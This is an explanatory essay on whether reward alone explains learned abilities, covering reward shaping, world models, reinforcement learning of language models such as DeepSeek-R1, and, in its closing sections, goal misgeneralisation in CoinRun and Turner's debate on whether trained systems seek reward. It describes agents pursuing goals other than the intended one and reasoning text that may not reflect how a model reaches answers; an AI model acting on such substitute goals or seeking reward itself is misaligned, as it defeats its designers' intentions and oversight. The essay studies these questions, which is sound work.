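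A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to avoid this problem. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising the situation is. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the usual factor that gives later rewards less weight. If Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on are the potentials of the situations an agent passes through, its extra rewards over n steps add up to

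(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the potential counts as 0 when the task ends, this leaves −Φ₀, which depends only on where the agent started. Every behaviour therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best behaviour stays the best.

Suppose a squirrel is 3 metres from a nut, γ is 1, and the potential is minus the distance in metres. Running straight to the nut earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 extra points. Running one metre towards it, one metre back and then straight there earns 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, which is also 3. If running back lost no points, the second route would earn 4, and the squirrel could earn unlimited points by going back and forth.

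The theorem also explains why the penalty for thirst in the simulations of Singh and colleagues could be too large. Those agents lost points at every step while they were thirsty. A penalty based on potentials would take points away once, when thirst began, and give them back after a drink, so the two would cancel however often the agent got thirsty and drank.

Wijmans and colleagues rewarded their blind navigators mostly for making progress towards the goal. An agent that began 20 metres away got about 20 points for covering the distance and 2.5 for stopping in the right place. If it stopped halfway, it kept the 10 points it had earned. This reward resembles shaping but is not quite the same, because the points for progress were more than a hint about how to reach the goal.

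The theorem guarantees nothing about learning. Suppose a robot is 2 metres from its goal, but a wall is in the way and the only route round it first takes the robot to a point 8 metres from the goal. If the potential is based on straight-line distance, the robot loses 6 points on the first part of the route and gains 8 on the rest. Going round is still the best behaviour, but a robot whose score falls after a few steps may never discover it.

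### Learning when there is no reward

Shaping turns a rare reward into a frequent one. An auxiliary training signal instead trains the same network on something else at the same time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to find apples and other objects in three-dimensional mazes, and to play Atari video games. The main reward was the score. The agents' network also had to learn how to change the image in each small square of the screen as much as possible, and to predict from a few recent images whether a reward was about to arrive.

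The agents did not have to act on these extra tasks, but the tasks changed the network that the agents used to see and remember. In the mazes, agents learned about ten times faster with the extra tasks than without them, and reached 87% of the score of expert human players. The extra tasks probably helped because most steps bring no reward. If an agent finds an apple once in 500 steps, it learns little about apples from the other 499. But every step brings a new image, and an 84-by-84-pixel image in three colours contains 21,168 numbers.

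DreamerV3 relies much more on such signals. Danijar Hafner and colleagues described it in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025). Its world model learns to compress each image into a short code, predict the next code and reward, and rebuild the image from the code. A second part of the program learns to choose actions that earn reward in sequences the world model generates.

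DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. In the video game Minecraft, it became the first program to collect a diamond without human examples or a planned series of lessons. Collecting a diamond takes a long chain of steps, including cutting wood, making tools and mining iron. The designers gave the program a reward of 1 the first time in each game that it obtained each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, with small adjustments for health. They also made blocks break faster, because an untrained program acting at random rarely keeps hitting one block for long enough. The program still had to discover how to get each item, but it could learn from the rewards which items mattered.

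Hafner and colleagues then tested which signals the world model needed. They stopped errors in predicting reward from changing the code in one version, and errors in rebuilding images in another, leaving the other signal in place each time. In both versions, the second part of the program still used reward to learn which actions to choose. Across 14 tasks, performance fell much further without the image signal than without the reward signal, so the program's knowledge of what it was looking at came mainly from trying to rebuild the images.

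However, reward can train a world model by itself if there is enough experience. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2020, searched without being given the rules. Its world model learned to predict only rewards, final results and good moves, and did not have to reconstruct the board. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues added another signal so that a similar program could learn Atari games from two hours of play. This signal trained the model's prediction of each next situation to match what the program then observed. With this and two other changes, the program did better than the average human tester.

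### Problem and solution

A defender of the reward-is-enough hypothesis can accept all these results. Silver and colleagues separate the problem, which is to maximise reward, from the solution, which is whatever agent does so. Rebuilding images is part of the solution. Hafner and colleagues kept it because it raised scores, and would presumably have dropped it if it had lowered them. A squirrel's eyes likewise help it satisfy its hunger, whether or not hunger trained them.

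This is a good defence of the explanatory claim. It explains why anyone should want a program to rebuild images of Minecraft, which a specialised goal does not. It also gives a way to choose between extra signals, because the same score can be used to judge them all.

If any helpful signal counts as part of the solution, however, no experiment with extra signals could show that reward is not enough. The hypothesis would then give engineers little guidance, since it would be equally compatible with a program that learned everything from its reward and one that learned nearly everything from images. The conjecture about trial and error is more relevant to that choice, but the evidence for it is mixed. AlphaZero, MuZero and the blind navigators learned a great deal from reward alone or nearly alone, but they needed millions of games or billions of steps. Extra signals have helped a lot when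 programs had less experience or had to learn from images full of detail.

The kind of extra signal also matters. Predicting the next image is a very general task that an agent could set for itself in any environment, because the next image always arrives a moment later. In 2016, Piotr Mirowski and colleagues at DeepMind used a more specific task, training agents in mazes to estimate how far away each part of the scene was, with the correct distances supplied by the simulator. These agents learned more quickly to find their way, but their designers had given them a specialised goal for perception, with its own correct answers. It would therefore be misleading to say that their sense of depth came from the reward for reaching the goal in the maze.

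### Goals that the agent sets itself

The defence would be stronger if agents could create their own extra goals and judge them by reward. Richard Sutton has worked on this since *Reward is enough*. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Sutton and colleagues considered how an agent should pursue a subgoal such as getting to a doorway. Most earlier methods ignored the main reward until the agent got there. Sutton and colleagues proposed that the agent should instead maximise

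rewards on the way + estimated value of the place where it stops + a bonus for reaching the subgoal

Suppose a squirrel's subgoal is to reach the top of an oak, where it gets a bonus of 10 and all places are otherwise equally good. It loses 6 points on the short route, which passes a dog, and 2 on a longer one. A squirrel that only wants to get there quickly takes the short route. One that also counts the rewards along the way gets 10 − 6 = 4 by the short route and 10 − 2 = 8 by the long one, so it learns to go round the dog. In small simulated worlds, Sutton and colleagues found that skills learned this way were much more likely to be useful for planning than skills whose subgoals ignored the main reward.

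The subgoal has to come from somewhere, and in 2025 Sutton presented a design called OaK (for "options and knowledge") in which the agent produces it:

1. The agent learns to detect features of its experience, such as being high up.
2. It makes a subgoal of each feature that seems important.
3. It learns a skill for reaching each subgoal.
4. It learns to predict what happens when it uses each skill.
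5. It plans with these predictions to earn more of the main reward.
6. It keeps the features that turned out to be useful for planning and replaces the others.

If this worked, the agent would have many specialised goals that no designer had chosen, and each would last only as long as it helped to earn reward. OaK is still an undemonstrated plan. Among other things, it needs neural networks that can keep learning for a lifetime without losing what they learned earlier. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two researchers have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep correcting its knowledge. If they are right, a designer could not choose all the useful subgoals in advance.

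In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, including Silver and Singh, automated part of the designer's job. People normally write the learning rule, which determines how an agent changes after each experience. Oh and colleagues used a second neural network as the rule instead. Their agents produced move probabilities along with several lists of numbers that had no meaning at first. The second network received the agents' moves and the rewards that followed, and set targets for both the probabilities and the numbers. The researchers trained many agents on 57 Atari games and adjusted the second network so that the agents it trained would earn more reward.

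The rule they discovered did better on these games than the best rules people had designed, and it also worked well on games that had not been used to discover it. The agents had learned to make predictions that nobody had specified. Some of the numbers changed shortly before a large reward arrived, for example, or before an agent became less certain about what to do. The designers still chose the form of the networks, and they also required the agents to estimate the future reward from each action.

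### Did reward produce the ability or select it?

There are two ways in which reward could be responsible for an ability. It could train the ability, as the results of games taught AlphaZero what a queen is worth. Or something else could train it, and reward could determine only whether the agent uses it and whether the designers keep it. To tell these apart, researchers could train a system once with the reward but without the other signals, and once with the other signals but without the reward. The results would mean:

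| | Ability appears without the reward | Ability does not appear without the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Appears without the other signals** | Either is enough to produce it | Reward produces it |
| **Does not appear without the other signals** | The other signals produce it, and reward can only select it | It needs both |

Zhong and colleagues found that the brains of mice came to distinguish leaves from circles whether or not the mice got water as a reward. Reward was therefore not necessary for that ability, although it did give the mice a reason to use it. The blind navigators built maps with no training signal besides reward, so reward was enough in their case, at least when it was calculated using a map of the house.

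Such tests need a fixed amount of experience, because an ability that is absent after a million steps may appear after a billion. They also need a measure of the ability itself. Hafner and colleagues measured scores, which show that rebuilding images helped DreamerV3 but not exactly which abilities it produced. A more direct test would train the world model without any reward and then check whether the locations of trees can be read from its code, the way McGrath and colleagues looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero.

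The learning rule of Oh and colleagues is harder to place in the table because reward acted on it at two levels. The second network set the targets for each agent's training, and was itself shaped by the total reward across many agents. An agent learned to anticipate a large reward because the rule trained it to, and the rule developed this way because agents that learned to do so scored more. The same two levels exist in a squirrel that gets hungry because its hungrier ancestors left more young. Removing the reward from a single agent's training would show only what the agent could learn from the finished rule. Researchers could test how far the rule itself depends on reward only by discovering a new rule with a different reward in the same games and comparing what the two sets of agents learn to predict.

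## What do language models show about prediction and reward?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin their training without reward. In this first stage, called pretraining, a neural network learns to predict text that people have written. Developers then train it further, partly with rewards. Neither reward maximisation nor specialised goals neatly explains the abilities of such a system. But because the rewards come later, researchers can test the same network before and after it receives any, which they can't do with an animal.

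### Predicting the next token

A token is a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the network receives the beginning of an existing text and gives every possible next token a probability. Training changes the network to reduce the penalty

−log₂ p

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 brings a penalty of 1, and a probability of 1/8 brings a penalty of 3.

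Suppose a text begins "The squirrel buried ten nuts and a thief took three, which left". A network that has learned only to expect a number might give "seven" a probability of 1/8. A network that can subtract might give it a probability of nearly 1, which makes its penalty close to 0. Predicting this kind of text well therefore requires subtraction, much as living in a wood with few nuts requires memory.

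The network does not act in a world, even if we call the penalty a negative reward. Its predictions don't change the next token, so a loss now can't lead to a benefit later, as it can when a squirrel buries a nut. This reward would also be only for correct prediction, like the reward for correct labels that Silver and colleagues exclude.

Prediction, like reward maximisation, is a general goal. Silver and colleagues discuss it in relation to language, where it had already helped with tasks from parsing to dialogue. But people also write down sums, chess games and computer programs, and predicting all of these well takes more than a knowledge of language. Prediction therefore leads to many abilities, as reward maximisation does under the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

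A defender of that hypothesis can reply that the text contains sums only because people had reasons to do them, so the network benefits from abilities that people developed in pursuit of their own rewards. That may explain where the text came from, but the network still learned to subtract by predicting it.

### Two doubts from 2021

Silver and colleagues doubted that prediction is enough for intelligence, because it gives an agent no principle for choosing actions. For example, suppose that in a chess position, 70% of players in the recorded games make a tempting move that wins 20% of the time, and the other 30% make a quiet move that wins 80% of the time. A perfect predictor gives the moves probabilities of 70% and 30%. A program that always plays the likelier move wins 20% of its games, and one that picks moves in proportion to their probabilities wins 38%. A program rewarded for winning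 learns to play the quiet move and wins 80%.

The doubt is correct, but users can avoid much of the problem. If each record begins with the result, a user can ask the program to continue a game that this player won. Among those games the share of quiet moves is 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%, and a program that picks moves in these proportions wins 58% of the time. This method requires no reward, but the user has to supply the goal.

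Silver and colleagues also doubted whether imitation can go beyond what people already do. In their example, a large collection of data on squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Similarly, no collection of text can contain the best thing to say about a disease that has not yet appeared. An agent that can act and see the results can find out where its knowledge is wrong and correct it.

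Language models have produced new mathematics, but those models had usually been trained with rewards as well as prediction, so their successes don't show what prediction alone could have achieved.

### Rewarding answers that a computer can check

For several years, developers used rewards mainly to make models more helpful, basing them on people's judgements of the answers. Mathematics and programming allow a different kind of reward, because a computer can check an answer without anyone's opinion. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The method works as follows:

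1. The researchers take a pretrained model, here DeepSeek-V3 Base, and give it a problem with a known answer.
2. The model writes a group of attempts, each with some reasoning followed by a final answer.
3. A program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. (Another reward is for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format.)
4. The program compares each attempt with the rest of its group.
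5. Training makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely.
6. The researchers repeat this with many other problems.

The comparison in step 4 is

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) notes that this method saves the expense of a separate scoring algorithm.

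When every attempt at a problem is wrong, the scores are all 0 and the model learns nothing. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the work for *Nature*, makes this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* and adds that DeepSeek therefore needed a model that was already a decent guesser. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 56% of the time. If it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts, only about one group in 63 does.

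An untrained network would almost never solve a mathematics problem. DeepSeek's models choose from about 129,000 tokens, so a network picking at random would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵¹ attempts. AlphaZero could start from random play because one side wins at least some games of chess or Go even when both play very badly, but a mathematics problem has no equally weak opponent to beat. With this method, at least, a network needs both pretraining and reward to learn to solve such problems.

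### What the reward taught DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues gave the model no worked solutions before training it with rewards, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what it tried. They tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. During training, its average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when they took the most common answer from several attempts. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average for human competitors.

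The model's answers also grew longer, reaching hundreds or thousands of tokens. It increasingly checked its steps, went back over them or tried another approach, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format. In one example, while solving an equation with nested square roots, it wrote "Wait, wait" and "aha moment", then started again. The word "wait" suddenly became more common at one point in training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model developed these strategies by itself, given the right incentives.

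Kambhampati is more sceptical. The reward goes to every token in a successful attempt, including any dead ends, so it doesn't single out the useful steps. A model could write "wait" more often because the word tends to appear in successful attempts, even if its written reasoning doesn't accurately record how it reaches its answer.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 Base already checked itself in such "aha moments" before it received any reward. They also traced some of the extra length to a flaw in the method, which spread each attempt's score over its tokens. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore received a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000, so wrong answers tended to get longer. The model had learned to check itself in pretraining, and the reward probably made this useful habit more frequent.

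Outside mathematics, programming and science, the reward taught the model much less. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and it was poor at writing and at following instructions. To produce the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers went back to the base model and alternated between examples and rewards:

| | R1-Zero | Base model after a few thousand examples | After rewards for reasoning | Finished R1 |
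|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Following instructions exactly | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| Preferred over a rival model's answers | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

Rewards for reasoning raised the mathematics score by 15 points but left instruction-following almost unchanged. That improved when the researchers supplied examples of it and, later, rewarded helpful answers. Silver and colleagues expect abilities to arise without being named in the reward, and self-checking partly fits that expectation. Following instructions doesn't, presumably because a set of mathematics problems hardly demands it. (The 59% doesn't show what examples can do without reward, because some of the examples came from R1-Zero.)

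### Did the reward create anything new?

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained on checked answers with the base models they came from. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success is

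1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 5%. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time but never the second, because it has settled on a method that works only for the first. The results would be:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 69% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50% |

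Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given many. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve.

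Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's solutions, gave models new ways of reasoning here, while training with reward did not. This contrasts with Silver and colleagues' worry that imitation would be confined to known behaviour. The result does not explain where the imitated model got its own methods.

A high pass@k can also come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a program that guessed at random would have a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. In 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues proposed counting a correct answer only if another model judged the reasoning correct too. By that measure, the trained models they tested on AIME problems stayed ahead however many attempts the models made.

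It is hard to define when an ability was "already there" before training. Every language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, and AlphaZero's untrained network gave some probability to every legal move. If any probability above zero counted, no training could ever create an ability. The size of the probability matters, especially in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 5% of the time completes five steps about once in 3 million attempts. If reward raises the figure to 90% per step, the model completes them 59% of the time, which for practical purposes is a new ability.

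### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, provides surprising evidence that reward can bring out existing habits. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding wrong answers by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers at random by 21.4 points.

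Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability to do better. Shao and colleagues noticed that it often reasoned by writing computer code, without running it, and that it was more accurate when it wrote code. The share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even when the rewards were random.

They suspect a safety limit in the training method, which stops a token's probability from changing by more than, say, a fifth of its current value in one update. A token with a probability of 5% can then rise only to 6%, while one at 90% never reaches its upper limit, because no probability can exceed 100%. The limit therefore favours whatever the model already does most, even when the rewards are random.

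Random rewards often failed with other families of models, so the result doesn't show that the content of a reward is generally unimportant. The Qwen model may also have seen the test questions before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60% of each question, and it completed more than half of them word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised, only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

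In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) asked why some models benefit more than others from the same reward. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 23 from 2, 3 and 7 (3 × 7 + 2). After the same training, a small Qwen model solved about 60% of the puzzles and a similarly sized Llama model from Meta solved about 30%. Before training, the Qwen model already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that were not working, while the Llama model rarely did either.

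The researchers then showed the Llama model examples of these habits before the rewards began, and it improved as much as the Qwen model, even when the examples ended in wrong answers, as long as they contained the habits. So the Llama model first needed some behaviour that the reward could strengthen, as does the squirrel that neither buries nuts nor remembers places.

### Evidence for new skills

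Other experiments suggest that training with reward can take a model beyond what its base model can do. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and other areas. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model had been strong, making many attempts helped the trained model less than it helped the starting model, much as Yue and colleagues would expect.

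Real problems are difficult to use because nobody knows everything a model saw in pretraining. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) avoided this by inventing functions that changed strings of letters and giving them meaningless names. One function might reverse a string and another repeat it, so that applying both to "nut" gives "tuntun". They first taught a model each function separately, then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that combined two functions, without reminding it what the functions did. The model then solved problems that combined more than two functions, which it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same two-function problems did not have this effect.

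This is better evidence of a new skill than a rise in a mathematics score, because the researchers knew what the model had already learned. It also makes the two sides easier to reconcile, since the model learned the separate functions by imitation and then learned to chain them through reward.

The order of the problems may matter as well. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take models beyond what the base model can do. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems, and the earlier figures show why that could help. If a model gets each of five steps right 5% of the time, only about one in 200,000 groups of 16 attempts contains a complete solution, so the model learns almost nothing from the reward. With one-step problems, more than half the groups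 contain a success. Once the model is reliable at one step, it can start to succeed at two, and eventually at problems it had no realistic chance of solving at first.

Yue and colleagues may therefore have described what usually happened under the training methods of early 2025 rather than a permanent limit. The experiments of Gandhi and Yuan are more helpful than comparing base and trained models for the original question of why an ability exists, because they show which part of the ability came from which kind of training.

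### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he said in a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

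No text that Claude learned from can have contained this proof, because nobody had one. A system that begins by imitating people can evidently go beyond what people have already done. We can't tell from the proof how much of it came from prediction, reward or Alpöge. Anthropic describes earlier Claude models as pretrained on text and later trained with reinforcement learning. To separate the contributions of these two stages, somebody would have to give the same problem, with the same guidance, to a version of the model that had received no rewards.

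The training of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that Silver worked on, is better documented. According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), by Thomas Hubert and colleagues, AlphaProof's network learned first from a lot of code and mathematical text, and then from proofs people had written in Lean. It then practised on tens of millions of problems and was rewarded whenever Lean accepted its proof. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. Here, too, imitation made the first successes possible, and training with reward then led to further ones.

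### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton think human data will become less useful. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over long periods, with rewards that come from the world. For example, a health assistant's reward might depend on a user's heart rate and sleep instead of on whether an expert liked its advice. They point out that a system trained to imitate the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and that people moved past such ideas by testing them against the world.

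Sutton estimates that language models contribute roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital, and he calls training on artificial data "a big mistake".

The standard example in the case against human judgement is move 37 of the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it later proved crucial to AlphaGo's win. If people had been rating the program's moves, they might have taught it not to play that one.

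But AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, and only then improved by playing against itself. Much like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it learned by imitation and then from reward, and the imitation did not stop it from finding the move. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, provides stronger support. It used no human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. Silver and colleagues (2017) also compared it with a similar network trained on human games, which was better at predicting professional players' moves but worse at Go.

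Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can simulate it perfectly and play millions of games quickly. Trials of a new medicine are too slow to repeat millions of times.

### A learner with no human data

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that intends to build such a system for far more than games. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company plans to build a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience, from basic movements to major discoveries, with no pretraining. Another investor, EQT Ventures, compares the law Darwin found for life to the one the company hopes to find for intelligence, which could "both explain it, and build it" (*On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence*).

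Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest first round of investment ever in Europe. Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on discovering learning rules automatically, will run its reinforcement learning. The company was ten months old in September and had no product, according to The Next Web's *Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports* (2026). So far, its existence shows what Silver believes but doesn't show whether he is right.

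According to the same article, Silver's agents learn inside simulated worlds. This brings back some human knowledge, because people have to build the simulator. The blind navigators' reward came from a map of each house, and a simulated world could similarly contain much of what its designers know about physics or other people. Sutton holds that the world is more complex than any simulator, so he has reason to worry about what a simulated world would leave out.

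Language would be a particularly interesting test. EQT Ventures expects the system to rediscover it, but an agent alone in a simulated wood would not need language because it would have nobody to warn or bargain with. The designers would have to add other agents worth cooperating with. If those agents developed a language with a grammar, without any human sentences to copy, Silver would have shown that reward in the right environment can produce one.

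## Does knowing the reward tell us what a system is after?

The reason an ability arose can be a poor guide to what an animal or machine now does with it. If Silver's company taught a system language through a single reward, its engineers would know why the system could talk, but they might not know what it would use language for.

Contraception is the usual example. Natural selection favoured sexual desire because it led to children, and presumably favoured planning because planners left more young. People now plan ahead and use contraception so that they can have sex without having children. Somebody who knew only that selection favours reproduction could have predicted the planning but not the contraception. As Langosco, Koch and colleagues point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), people tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants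 they have.

### Reward as a force that shapes the learner

Selection works through internal rewards that only usually go along with fitness, so the gap in the human case is not surprising. Machines might be simpler, because engineers choose their reward directly. But in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that a machine need not seek its reward either. Turner mainly discusses methods that adjust a network after each attempt, roughly like this:

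change to the network = step size × reward × direction that makes the actions it took more likely

Some training methods scale each change to the network by the reward. A reward of 10 changes the network ten times as much as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. DeepSeek's method is a variant of this. Such methods work even if the network never observes the reward, so the network may contain no information about reward.

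Suppose somebody trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that result, such as spotting rubbish and carrying it to the bin. The robot may later discover what the button does, but Turner sees no reason why it should then seize the button, since training has strengthened tidying and not button-seeking. To test whether the robot is after reward, he suggests checking whether it reliably chooses reward without a tidy room over a tidy room without reward.

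One objection is that training favours networks that earn a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce networks that seek reward. Turner replies that training equally favours networks that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If every bin is red, a robot that looks for red objects earns just as much reward.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a better objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of learning methods. When a program like AlphaZero searches to the end of a game, the true result replaces the network's estimate. With enough searching, the program will sacrifice a piece whenever that makes a win more likely, even if its network has learned to overvalue pieces. Turner replies that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from its network, not from searching with the true reward. Both arguments imply that the more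 a program plans with the reward itself, the more likely it is to be after reward.

Turner has also accepted an objection to his argument that a learner would acquire other goals before it knew what reward was. A language model has read about rewards long before it receives one, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, sensibly holds that being trained with reward doesn't by definition make a system seek it, but that some trained systems may turn out to do so.

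### The coin and the wall

Langosco and colleagues showed experimentally that an agent can learn a goal other than its reward. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. It trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

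The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

More training on the same levels could not have corrected this, because an agent whose goal was the coin and an agent whose goal was to go right would have run to the same place and earned the same 10 points in every level. Many goals fitted this one reward, much as many rewards fitted the squirrel's behaviour in the earlier example. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, and going right doesn't require an agent to recognise a coin.

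The mistake would have been easy to miss from the agent's score alone. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels. But a program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%, because the coin was often on the way. The trained agent probably did slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters. In one level it kept jumping against the end wall and never went back for the coin, which was visible behind it.

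A small change to the training levels made a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more often if it had been in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. Suppose that an agent that ignores coins gets 59% of the moved ones and all the others. Its average reward is then

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.9 ≈ 9.92

which is less than 1% below the maximum. A designer who looked only at the average would hardly notice the difference, yet it was enough to change what the agents learned to pursue. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) report in *Goal Misgeneralization* that it was also enough to spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level. Agents trained this way found coins anywhere.

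Both remedies require designers to know which two goals to separate. Armstrong and colleagues, who were promoting their company's method, had a program work out two possible rewards from new levels that gave it no reward. A person then chose between them by looking at two pictures. With this one choice, the agent's success rate rose to 71.7%.

It was also hard to say exactly what goal the original agent had learned, because two parts of its network had learned different substitutes for the same reward. One part chose actions, and the other, the critic, estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to positions at the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, away from the positions that its critic rated highest.

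If "going right" counts as a goal, researchers may be able to find a goal to fit any behaviour. Langosco and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether a goal predicts an agent's path better than a fixed rule for reacting to nearby squares does. They tried this on paths they had constructed. The goal was a much better explanation than the rule for a path that led efficiently to the wrong square, but not for one that mostly wandered at random.

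### Earlier training leaves traces

A system's goals can also depend on rewards it no longer receives. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. They trained many of the agents to find a different object next, then let every agent choose between two objects in 276 combinations. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second.

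In their model of this effect, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both until the total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that this level is 4 and that colour and shape are equally easy to learn. The values are then:

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red crosses, then black crosses | 2 | 1 | 3 |
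| Black crosses only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When the second stage begins, a black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape, so training adds only 1 to the value of each feature. The agent ends up valuing a black cross at 4 and a red cross at 5, so it would choose the red one even though all its recent rewards came from black ones.

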